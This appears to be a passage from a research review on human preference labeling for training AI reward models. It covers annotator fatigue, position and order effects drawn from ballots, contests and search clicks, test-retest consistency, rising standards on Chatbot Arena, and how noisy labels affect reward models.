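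Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and standards for borderline cases, and that tests and deadlines led the students to spread out their later work. But the gaps between students grew from less than a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the last, so their effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed over the two months. Students working side by side could also have reached near-perfect agreement on tweets that often fall between negative and neutral by discussing them, since the software hid their labels from one another but couldn't stop them from talking.

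Tiredness from a long sitting is also unlikely to explain the whole decline. At 9 seconds per tweet, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes to label, and the students spread the last batch over a month. With only three annotators, a change in one or two people's habits could account for much of the result.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) found signs of improvement in a larger group. Their 25 annotators, who included psychologists, parents and teenagers, looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. Because the first and last rounds used the same texts, harder material can't explain a difference between them.

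| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per dialogue | 6.56 minutes | 5.86 minutes |
| Certainty about answers (out of 5) | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Reported workload | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Annotators were faster and more certain in the second round, but agreement across the whole group rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which is not a significant change. Markiewicz and colleagues also gave a language model each round's labels as examples and had it find the techniques in other dialogues. With 30 examples, the overlap between the model's answers and the annotators' (where 1 is perfect) was 0.521 using the first round's labels and 0.536 using the second's.

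This is fairly weak evidence of greater skill. The task had no correct answers, people may have sped up partly because they remembered the dialogues, and a question-and-answer session after the first round may have helped them. They also reported more effort and frustration in the second round and rated their own performance lower. They may well have been learning and tiring at the same time.

The Setswana and social influence projects don't necessarily contradict each other. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured whether people agreed on new items, while Markiewicz and colleagues gave people the same items twice. Annotators can each become more practiced while their standards diverge, especially if they work alone and rarely discuss difficult cases.

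### The rater-state hypothesis

Researchers usually treat a tired labeler as a source of random error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could also push many labelers' preferences in the same direction. For example, people under sustained stress might favor responses that offer immediate, strong emotional reassurance over calmer, more useful ones. A reward model trained on their labels could then learn to score reassurance too highly.

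A Bradley-Terry model can let its scores depend on the labeler's state, so that the training data reflect an average over labelers' states. Suppose rested labelers prefer a calm answer 70 percent of the time and strained ones prefer it 40 percent of the time. If half the labels come from each state, the recorded preference is 55 percent, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not bring it closer to 70. If labelers' states instead varied independently around a stable preference, the effect would resemble ordinary noise and shrink with more data.

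Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it and report no measured effect. They make five predictions and propose a pilot study that would look for signs of the bias in the responses of publicly available models. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and that much less concerns people who rank chatbot responses. Strain could carry over if the same people do both jobs.

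Auditing a finished model's style would give weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a model can become overly reassuring for many other reasons, including its instructions and its users' genuine preferences. Comparing the same person's judgments of the same pairs under different working conditions would test it more directly. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets usually lack the records this needs, such as time on task, breaks, workload and what the person had read earlier.

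### Hours of reading long responses

The survey experiments show that repetition alone doesn't quickly ruin people's choices, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a long shift of reading. A person choosing between two imaginary candidates saw at most 40 short table entries per choice. A labeler comparing thirty pairs of 300-word responses has 18,000 words to read, which takes 75 minutes at 240 words a minute, before any rereading or fact-checking. Krosnick's theory predicts more satisficing when tasks are harder, and the political scientists who ran the candidate surveys warned that fatigue might set in sooner with complex or unfamiliar subjects.

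Survey researchers check whether a few known attributes, such as price or party, still predict people's choices, but a developer needs to measure something different. A tired labeler could stop noticing false claims and remain just as predictable by still preferring clear, well-organized answers. μ might even rise if the labeler judged only by length or formatting.

The dialogue project comes closer to preference labeling in the time each item takes, at about six minutes per dialogue. At that rate, each person worked about 17 hours in the main phase, but over two weeks, so the results concern practice over many sittings more than fatigue within one.

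Developers can measure fatigue in their own data by repeating some pairs from early in a shift near its end, mixed in with new ones. Half of the repeated pairs should keep their original order and half should swap it, so that the developer can distinguish a stronger bias toward one side from a general loss of consistency. Some pairs should contain a known factual error, since a labeler who has stopped checking facts may still give the same answer twice. The results would also show whether session limits or breaks are likely to help.

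## Order effects in elections, contests and ranked lists

Voters, contest judges and people reading lists on a screen often make choices with real consequences, and the records of those choices cover far more people than a laboratory can test. The most useful records come from places where a lottery or a rotation sets the order. Otherwise, an option in a good position may have been popular already, and nobody can tell whether its popularity or its position helped it. These records also help to separate options that people never looked at from options that they looked at but judged worse because of their position, which preference data usually mixes together.

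### Names on a ballot

In Ohio, officials change the order of candidates from one precinct to the next. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) used this rotation to study 118 races in the state's three largest counties in 1992. It found a statistically significant order effect in 57 races, or 48 percent. Nearly all of these effects favored the candidate listed first, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. That average leaves out the races with no significant effect, so the typical gain was smaller. Still, four races could have had a different winner if every precinct had used the same order.

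Order mattered more when voters had less information about the candidates. The effect was 1.3 points larger when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties, and 1.6 points larger in the races with the least newspaper coverage than in those with the most. For George Bush and Bill Clinton, the main presidential candidates in 1992, being listed first instead of last changed their share of the vote by less than half a point in every county, which could easily be due to chance.

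Miller and Krosnick found that the effect of name order was about 1.8 points smaller for the last races on a long ballot than for the first, after adjusting for differences in publicity and party labels. They had expected voters to tire and rely more on order toward the end. Voters may not have been tired, or they may have started choosing at random, which favors no position and so would hide the influence of order.

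Before each statewide election, California officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random and list the candidates in that order in the first of 80 districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) analyzed 80 races with 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002. The table shows how many percentage points candidates gained on average from being listed first instead of anywhere else.

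| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Green | 0.56 | 3.15 |
| Libertarian | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

Major-party candidates gained nothing measurable from being listed first in general elections, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain of up to one percentage point. In primaries, where the party label can't help voters tell a party's candidates apart, being listed first raised the vote share of Democrats and Republicans by about two points. That gain may have exceeded the winner's margin in 7 of the 59 primaries. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found a similar pattern in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, where candidates in 71 of 79 contests did best when listed first.

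Ho and Imai also show that rotating candidates' names can still produce a misleading estimate. An earlier analysis of the 2000 presidential election in California concluded that George W. Bush received 9.5 points more when his name came first than when it came last. With seven candidates and 80 districts, Bush was in each position in only 11 or 12 districts, and the districts where he came first happened to have more registered Republicans. Comparing first place with all the other positions cuts the estimate to about one point, which is not statistically significant. Ohio's rotation is less prone to such chance differences because most of the countywide races covered more than a thousand precincts, and Miller and Krosnick found no sign that the groups of precincts differed. A developer who changes the layout only once per large batch of prompts, instead of drawing a new order for each pair,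 risks confusing differences between batches with an effect of order, as happened in the California analysis.

Estimates for obscure races vary widely. Darren Grant, quoted on Gelman's blog (2018), reports that moving from last to first on Texas ballots raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points in judicial and other little-known races. That is several times the effect in Ohio.

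### Does stopping early explain the advantage?

Ho and Imai explain their results with a simple model in which reading about each additional candidate takes effort. Voters stop when the next candidate no longer seems worth the effort, so order should matter more when there are more candidates and less information about them. This is a form of satisficing, and it fits the California results fairly well.

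Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, found evidence that it can't be the whole explanation. They studied 7,846 elections for California city councils and school boards, where the lottery sets a single order for all precincts. If order made no difference, the first candidate on the list should have won 50.3 percent of the time, but first-listed candidates won 55.1 percent of the time. About one in ten of those who would otherwise have lost therefore won because they were listed first. Candidates in the middle of the list were hurt most by their position.

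Many of these elections filled two or three seats, and voters could choose as many candidates as there were seats. The first candidate listed won 6.9 percentage points more often than the second. Reading down the list and voting for the first acceptable candidates shouldn't produce this gap, because a voter with at least two votes can't run out of them before reaching the second name.

This test assumes that voters know they have several votes. In one school board election with three seats, about two-thirds of those who voted in that race cast all three votes, so many did know. Stronger candidates also gained more from being listed first than weaker ones, which would not happen if the advantage came only from uninformed voters ticking the top name. Being listed first seems to help a candidate even among voters who go on to consider others.

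### Judges who watch every performance

In some contests, late performers have the advantage instead. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, studied juries that judge performances one after another. According to CBS News, the data came from 47 Eurovision Song Contests and the European and World Figure Skating Championships of 1994 to 2000. CBS also reported that singers who appeared later received higher scores. A newspaper report that Dean quotes in *Important Eurovision research* gives the last act a 13 percent chance of winning and the first act 6 percent. The late advantage appeared whether judges scored after each performance or at the end, as Discover reported in *And the Last Shall Be First*, so fading memories of the early acts are unlikely to be the only cause.

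How much these results prove depends on how each contest set its order. Eurovision's organizers drew lots, as did skating officials for the first round. In the second round, skaters with better first-round scores went later, so high scores late in that round partly reflect skill. Yet skaters who drew a late start in the first round did better in both rounds, probably because the late start raised their first-round score, which earned them another late start. In team gymnastics, coaches deliberately send their best gymnast out last, as Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) note in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*.

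Even when contestants perform in random order, later ones may score higher because they really perform better, for example because they know what score they have to beat. AI responses don't have this problem, because the text is the same wherever it appears. If a developer randomizes the order and later responses still score higher, the cause is how people judge them.

Unkelbach and Memmert also describe how judges avoid extreme scores early in a sequence, presumably because they don't yet know how good the rest will be. This would lower the scores of outstanding early performances and raise those of terrible ones, so it better explains why early acts seldom win than why average scores rise. The same habit could affect labelers who score responses one at a time, as InstructGPT's labelers did before ranking them.

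Bruine de Bruin points out that a random draw gives every contestant the same chance of a good position but does not reduce the order effect. Likewise, even when a developer randomizes positions, each preference label still comes from one order.

### An emailed list of papers

Unlike contest judges, newsletter readers can stop before the end. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails a list of its new working papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, studied about two years of these lists, which averaged 20 papers. The papers appeared in the order that staff finished checking them. Nobody had tried to influence this order, and it was unrelated to signs of quality such as having a highly cited author.

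The first paper on a list received about 33 percent more views, 29 percent more downloads and 27 percent more citations than the others. The last paper also received more views and downloads, but not significantly more citations. Expertise did little to reduce the effect of being listed first, since people at universities still viewed the first paper about 28 percent more.

Feenberg and colleagues think skimming best explains these results, with busy readers glancing at a few prominent places and moving on. This fits with the first paper's advantage being larger in long lists and seeming smaller in July and August, when academics have more time. Satisficing and growing fatigue both predict a gradual decline down the list, and views did fall by about 1 percent with each place, but neither explains why the first paper did so much better than the second. After these findings, the NBER began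 to randomize the order.

Citations rose by nearly the same proportion as downloads, even though citing a paper takes far more effort than clicking on one and authors usually have time to look for the best paper to cite. This would happen if position mainly affected how many people noticed a paper, and those people then judged it on its merits. The citation estimate is imprecise, so this is only a rough check.

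### Unexamined and disfavored options

People can pass over an option because they never examined it or because they examined it and liked it less. A simple model separates the two:

chance of choosing an option = chance of examining it × chance of choosing it once examined

Suppose 20 percent of the people who examine any paper download it. If 90 percent of readers examine the first paper in a list and 45 percent examine the tenth, the download rates will be 18 and 9 percent. Anyone who reads those rates as a measure of quality will conclude the first paper is twice as good. An analyst who knows how often people examine each position can correct for this, for example with inverse-propensity weighting, which gives more weight to choices from positions that people rarely examine. This correction is not enough if position also changes what people think of an option they have examined.

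Download records contain only the final choice. To find out which results people looked at before choosing, Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of students who used Google to answer ten questions (*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, 2005). Students who clicked on the first result had already looked at the second 57 percent of the time and the fifth 9 percent. A click on the first result is therefore almost no evidence that the fifth is worse. Students who clicked on the third result had already looked at the first 74 percent of the time and the second 83 percent, so their clicks are much better evidence that they preferred the third result to the first two.

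Students looked at Google's top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more, so a failure to look can't explain the gap. However, Google tries to put the best result first, so the students may have been right to prefer it.

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) secretly changed Google's results for a second group of students. They randomly assigned students to see the normal order, the top two results swapped, or the whole page reversed. None of the students suspected a change, but they did react to the quality of the results. With the page reversed, they looked at more results, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.7 to 4.0.

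Even so, Joachims and colleagues concluded that students clicked on highly placed results more often than their relevance justified, even when they had looked at a more relevant result, a tendency they call trust bias. They also found a context effect, in which clicks depended on the quality of the other results on the page. The second group had usable eye tracking for only 16 students, so the study is better evidence that trust bias exists than of how large it is.

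### Paid labelers and ordinary users

The search study also used five judges, who worked much like paid labelers. The researchers shuffled the search results, and the judges ranked them by how promising they looked. When two judges each preferred one of a pair of results, they chose the same one 89.5 percent of the time. For the second group of students, the judges ranked larger sets that combined the results of several searches, and agreement fell to 82.5 percent. Joachims and colleagues suspect that the larger sets and a less concise setup lowered agreement.

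A paid labeler who must score every response resembles these judges or a skating jury. A labeler who does the job properly examines every response, so any remaining order effect comes from how they judge the responses. Results from the contests and the multi-seat elections suggest that such effects can be large and can favor either end of a sequence. Trust bias should be weaker, because labelers have no reason to think the better response comes first, especially if the developer tells them the order is random.

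Someone using a chatbot or an image generator for themselves is more like the newsletter reader, because when the software offers several drafts, they can take the first acceptable one and never look at the rest. The developer may then record a preference for that draft over alternatives the user didn't see. A user who picks the third of four drafts has probably looked at the first two, so that choice is better evidence of a preference than picking the first.

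Even paid labelers may skip some responses when hurried, as users do. In a full ranking, they still have to place the responses they didn't read, and the ranking alone won't show which ones those were.

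## Order effects and consistency measured in AI preference data

There is less direct evidence on order effects in AI preference labels than in elections or telephone polls. Much of it is data on how often the first or second response won, which is weak evidence of an order effect unless the responses in both positions were equally good. A few researchers have tested whether swapping the order changes human labelers' choices, and others have checked whether people give the same answer when they see the same responses again.

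### Counting wins by position

NVIDIA has published two large sets of human preference labels with position counts. For the earlier set, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They rated both responses for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which was better and by how much. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three verdicts closest to one another and rounded the result, but dropped the pair if even those three were far apart.

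The second response won 41.6 percent of the tasks and the first won 36.5 percent. In the rest, the verdicts averaged out to no preference. With about 9,100 tasks, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favored the response they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often. Annotators also rated the second response more helpful in 39.3 percent of tasks and the first in 33.9 percent, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, since either would produce such a gap.

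Most of the gap between the second and first responses comes from slight preferences. Annotators judged the second response slightly better in 18.5 percent of tasks and the first slightly better in 14.8 percent. Among stronger preferences, the figures were 23.1 and 21.7 percent. If the second responses had been much better, the gap among stronger preferences should have been larger, so the pattern looks more like a habit of favoring the second response when the two are close. This is only a hint, because second responses from a slightly better model could also win mostly by small margins.

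The later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), shows almost no overall lean toward the first or second response. It contains 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators, who used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The mean was −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.95. However, the dataset's four parts do not all lean the same way.

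| Part of the dataset | Samples | Mean preference |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.030 |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 0.023 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.042 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 |

Annotators who judged code favored the first response on average, while the other groups slightly favored the second. The effect in code is too large to be chance and about twice the size of the one in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the mean was 0.065. It could again come from the models, the annotators or both. The researchers describe position bias as low because every mean is small compared with the standard deviation. But the standard deviation mainly reflects how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other, so it will be large in any dataset with many strong verdicts. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the mean was less than 4 percent of the standard deviation,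 yet the win rates of the two positions differed by five percentage points.

Opposite position biases can cancel out between annotators, just as they can between parts of a dataset. If half of the annotators choose the first of two evenly matched responses 62 percent of the time and the other half choose it 38 percent of the time, the overall count is even, although position affects everyone's labels. This does little harm to a comparison of two models if annotators and positions are assigned at random. It can do more harm if annotators with the same bias judge most of the material on one subject. To detect these biases, a developer needs to know who gave each label and count each person's choices separately.

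Randomizing the order of options doesn't always separate position bias from correct choices. In *PerSo* (2026), people and language models chose between two persuaders shown in random order, but the correct answer still came second in most of the cases that the human annotators saw. The researchers therefore warn that the annotators' choices partly reflect correct answers instead of position bias.

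### Swap tests

A swap test shows the same two responses in both orders, which avoids the problem of unequal responses. The largest such test with human labelers is in *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), which compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers working for the data company Karya read two responses on a smartphone, chose one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. The researchers repeated 10 percent of the pairs, or about 1,970, with the responses swapped. On average, more than 90 percent of the verdicts stayed the same. Each model also appeared equally often in both positions, and neither position won noticeably more often.

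This is good evidence that order had little effect on the final verdicts, but weaker evidence about individual annotators, because each verdict was the majority of three. Suppose every annotator picks the better response 94 percent of the time when it comes first and 84 percent of the time when it comes second. One annotator's choices would match across the two orders in 80 percent of pairs, while the majority's would match in 92 percent. A ten-point order effect in every annotator could therefore go unnoticed. Developers who collect one label per pair have no majority vote to reduce the effect of order.

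The pairs in PARIKSHA were probably also easier to judge than most. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small models with little training in Indian languages, and annotators complained of many grammatical errors in some languages. Order is unlikely to change the verdict when one response is barely readable.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, showed each of 75 crowdworkers 15 pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 30 comparisons per worker. Workers clicked one button to reveal the first answer and another to reveal the second, which made the reading order more certain than if both had appeared at once. They then had to choose one of the two. The researchers counted a pair as biased if a worker chose the same position both times, and they report order bias in 20 percent of pairs.

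That figure alone does not show a bias toward either position. Someone who flips a coin for each choice will pick the first position both times in 25 percent of pairs, the second position both times in 25 percent, and the same response both times in 50 percent. The table compares a coin-flipper with two invented labelers who each pick the first position both times in 20 percent of pairs.

| Labeler | First position both times | Second position both times | Same response both times | Lean toward first |
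|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 points |
| Erratic, with no lean | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 points |
| Steadier, but favors the first | 20% | 2% | 78% | 18 points |

The lean is the share of pairs in which the first position won in both orders, minus the share in which the second position won in both. It equals how much more often a response wins when it comes first than when it comes second. Koo and colleagues give only the worse figure for people, which appears to be the larger of these two shares. If so, the lean could be anything from zero to 20 points in either direction, and between 20 and 40 percent of pairs got contradictory verdicts. Four AI judges contradicted themselves in this way in 24 to 53 percent of pairs in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026).

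The human figure may even make the workers look more consistent than they were. All 30 comparisons in a task concerned answers to one question, so workers could have recognized a pair and repeated their earlier choice. However, they had no tie option, so any who saw no difference between two answers had to guess. This and the lack of a majority vote could help explain why verdicts changed more often than in PARIKSHA.

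### Votes from programmers and website visitors

Volunteers who use a tool for their own purposes have less reason than paid labelers to read both responses. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that shows programmers two suggested completions, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one, and Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one. Over three months, 1,642 people accepted 11,604 completions, and the software counted each acceptance as a vote.

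The extension randomized the order and recorded which model was on top, so researchers could use its log to check whether people favored the top completion. The main results rank the models but do not compare the two positions. Chi and colleagues take the median vote time of seven seconds as a sign that people considered both completions. This is weak evidence, because half of the votes took less than seven seconds and someone could spend that time reading only the top completion.

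*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused this data but kept only the votes for the second completion, in case people had accepted the first without looking at the other. This is a reasonable way to find votes that probably involved a comparison, but it discards every case in which a careful programmer preferred the first completion. It also means the preferred completion is always second, so unless researchers reshuffle the filtered pairs, an AI judge that always picks the second completion will appear to agree with programmers every time.

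Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, offers a much larger sample. Its public log gives the two models and the vote for about 1.8 million comparisons. If the site assigns models to the left and right sides at random, counting how often each side wins would show whether visitors as a group favor one side. The count would not reveal opposite biases in different visitors, because they would offset each other in the total.

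### Sets of more than two responses

Koo and colleagues also had six crowdworkers individually rank 13 responses to each of 50 questions by dragging them into order, which took about 5.8 minutes per question. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. The score averaged 0.54 among these workers and 0.39 in the order-bias experiment, which used pairs.

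This difference does not show that people judge better in larger sets. The researchers chose the six workers after carefully reviewing their answers in a trial round, and these workers ranked every response directly. For the experiment with pairs, the researchers had to build rankings from a small random sample of comparisons, in which some models appeared several times and others not at all.

Neither these tasks nor the ranking datasets described earlier randomly assigned labelers to see different numbers of responses, so they cannot show whether people judge AI responses differently in sets of two, four or nine. PRISM comes closer because participants saw fewer than four responses when a model failed or was slow. But those failures were not random. They removed particular models and may have been more common for particular prompts, so the smaller sets also differed in other ways.

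### Repeating a judgment after three days

To estimate how often verdicts change for reasons other than position, researchers can ask people to judge the same pair again later.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated some of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). They did so 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 percent of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Because the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable, they used only the strong ones to train and test their reward model.

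If people picked their usual favorite 80 percent of the time, with each choice independent of the last, they would repeat their choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The true repeat rate could easily be ten points higher or lower than the measured one, because the sample is small and came from only ten people. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be chance. The study counted participants as inconsistent if they picked a favorite and later called the two answers "about the same," even though moving from a slight preference to none is a small change.

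These pairs weren't typical of preference data either. The researchers chose pairs whose answers differed greatly in how they used personal information, which should make the answers easier to tell apart. But people may be unsure how they feel about a chatbot that mentions their job or family. If the answers stayed on the same sides in both sessions, a tendency to favor one side would also have made people look more consistent.

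Careful people can also disagree with one another. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) gave four interested computer science students unlimited time to assess answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on five aspects, including reasoning and writing style. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is what guessing would produce. A developer who removes labelers for disagreeing with others on such questions could easily remove careful ones.

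In a separate simulation, Zhao and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones. Of three test models, one rose five places in the ranking of 64 models, one fell five, and one did not move. Random votes can therefore change a ranking, but the researchers could not estimate how many real votes are random.

### Are unstable ratings preferences at all?

A person who changes their answer may have had no preference to begin with, rather than having made a slip. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that developers should test for this before they decide how to combine people's labels. They distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a view formed on the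 spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, although it may still be somewhat unsettled.

The evidence comes from two datasets with ratings out of 100. In PRISM, participants rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers looked for cases in which one person had rated two very similar items, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. The ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent).

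They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent in 56 percent of cases, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20 percent unless annotators with many similar items were far more consistent than those with few. Someone with only one or two such cases can easily have a rate of 50 or 100 percent, so the overall rate is probably the better measure of inconsistency.

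The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57 percent classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate for all PRISM ratings.

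A context effect could explain some of the same cases. PRISM participants saw up to four responses at the start of a conversation, and the alternatives shown with a given response could differ each time. A participant with consistent preferences might give a plain greeting a middling score beside three similar greetings and a low score beside a warmer reply. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare ratings of the same response shown with the same alternatives.

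PluriHarms compared ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technically worded version. However, this comparison used only three pairs of prompts, and the annotators were rating prompts instead of choosing between AI responses.

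Annotators with below-median inconsistency also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings could come from the scale, because someone who rates most prompts close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

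One objection Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that existing statistical models could account for the problem by giving each annotator or item its own error term. They agree that such models exist, but reply that the four kinds of answer need different treatment. A developer might discard a non-attitude, rewrite a faulty question, and keep a weak preference as useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75 percent of contexts can be a weak but real preference worth training on.

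Inattention is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency. The researchers report that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and was related to the wording and content of the items. But people who pass one check can still be careless later, as Atsusaka and Kim found in their survey of rankings. The argument against inattention is also stronger for the PluriHarms results than for the greeting in PRISM, which someone could have rated at random because it hardly seemed to matter.

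Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to possible objections. They argue that averaging over many labels does not remove systematic errors, that repeating a small share of questions would be affordable, and that human judgments will remain important for safety and personalization even as models learn from tasks with checkable answers. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent labels improves a reward model. Their results support checking for unstable answers more strongly than discarding them.

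### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

People's standards can also change over months as they get used to better AI. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They included only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters did not know which models they were judging, and could choose the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad".

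For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. But when visitors picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. Their choices were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell during the first months, when the site had few votes on a small set of early models.

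Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, so the increase did not come only from new visitors replacing old ones. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Harder prompts are another possible cause, but the share still rose by 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts without follow-up questions.

These results fit the idea, from Hellström's model of sensory judgments, that people compare what they see with a reference level based on past experience. The reference seems to change slowly, since visitors were no harsher just after seeing a strong model than after seeing a weak one. Mathur and colleagues found that annotators' previous labels influenced their next ones, but the Arena test covers only whether the quality of the previous models makes people reject both answers.

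Chen and colleagues could not measure how much other AI their voters had used. Average model quality on the site rose at an almost steady rate, so they could not separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. They also could not tell whether people demanded better answers or had learned to notice more flaws. They identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

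The results suggest that, in preference labeling, choices between two responses are more stable over time than judgments of whether a response is good enough. Many datasets combine both kinds of judgment. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a single annotator could remove a sample by judging neither response valid. If annotators' standards rise during a long project, they may still prefer the same responses but reject more pairs, which would gradually change the kinds of comparison used to train the reward model.

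## What order and set effects do to trained models

A standard reward model scores each response on its own, without any information about where it appeared on the screen. Whether labelers' bias toward one position changes the trained model therefore depends on which responses appeared in that position.

### When a position lean reaches the reward model

Suppose a developer compares two equally good chatbots and always shows the first one's answers on the left, and the labelers give the left side a half-point bonus. The first chatbot wins 62 percent of the time, and the reward model can fit those wins only through features of the text. If the first chatbot uses more bullet points, the reward model can learn to add half a point for bullet points, and a chatbot trained on its scores will use more of them.

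The effect is smaller when a chatbot's answers appear more often, but not always, on one side. If the first chatbot's answers appear on the left in 60 percent of pairs, it wins 52 percent of the time and its style gets a bonus of about a tenth of a point.

If software randomizes the order of every pair, the position bonus helps each kind of response equally often, so the reward model can't learn to associate it with anything in the text. The bonus then acts as noise, which shrinks the gaps between scores without changing how the responses rank. If labelers would prefer one response 80 percent of the time without it, the true gap is 1.39 points. A half-point bonus reduces the estimate to 1.31, and a very strong bonus of two points reduces it to 0.66.

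Some newer reward models read both responses at once and can directly learn to prefer a position. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), order affected one such model's scores 1.5 times as much as content did. The paper's first version had reported 95.2 percent accuracy after the second pass through the training data, but its test pairs always put the preferred response first. In random order, accuracy would have been 57.1 percent. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested another model, RRM-7B, on instruction following. Its accuracy was 75.8 percent with one response order and 29.6 percent with another.

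### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect of noise by randomly flipping labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For a model with 86 million parameters, flipping 16 percent of labels halved the average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses. Halving the gap for a model with 2 billion parameters took 33 percent. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling only 0.9 percentage points when 10 percent of labels were flipped, so a developer who tracks accuracy alone could easily miss the damage.

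Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were flipped, the reward model trained on them made picks that were no better than random, although its own scores for the picks kept rising as the number of responses grew. Its scores also correlated more strongly with response length than the original model's did (0.39 versus 0.16).

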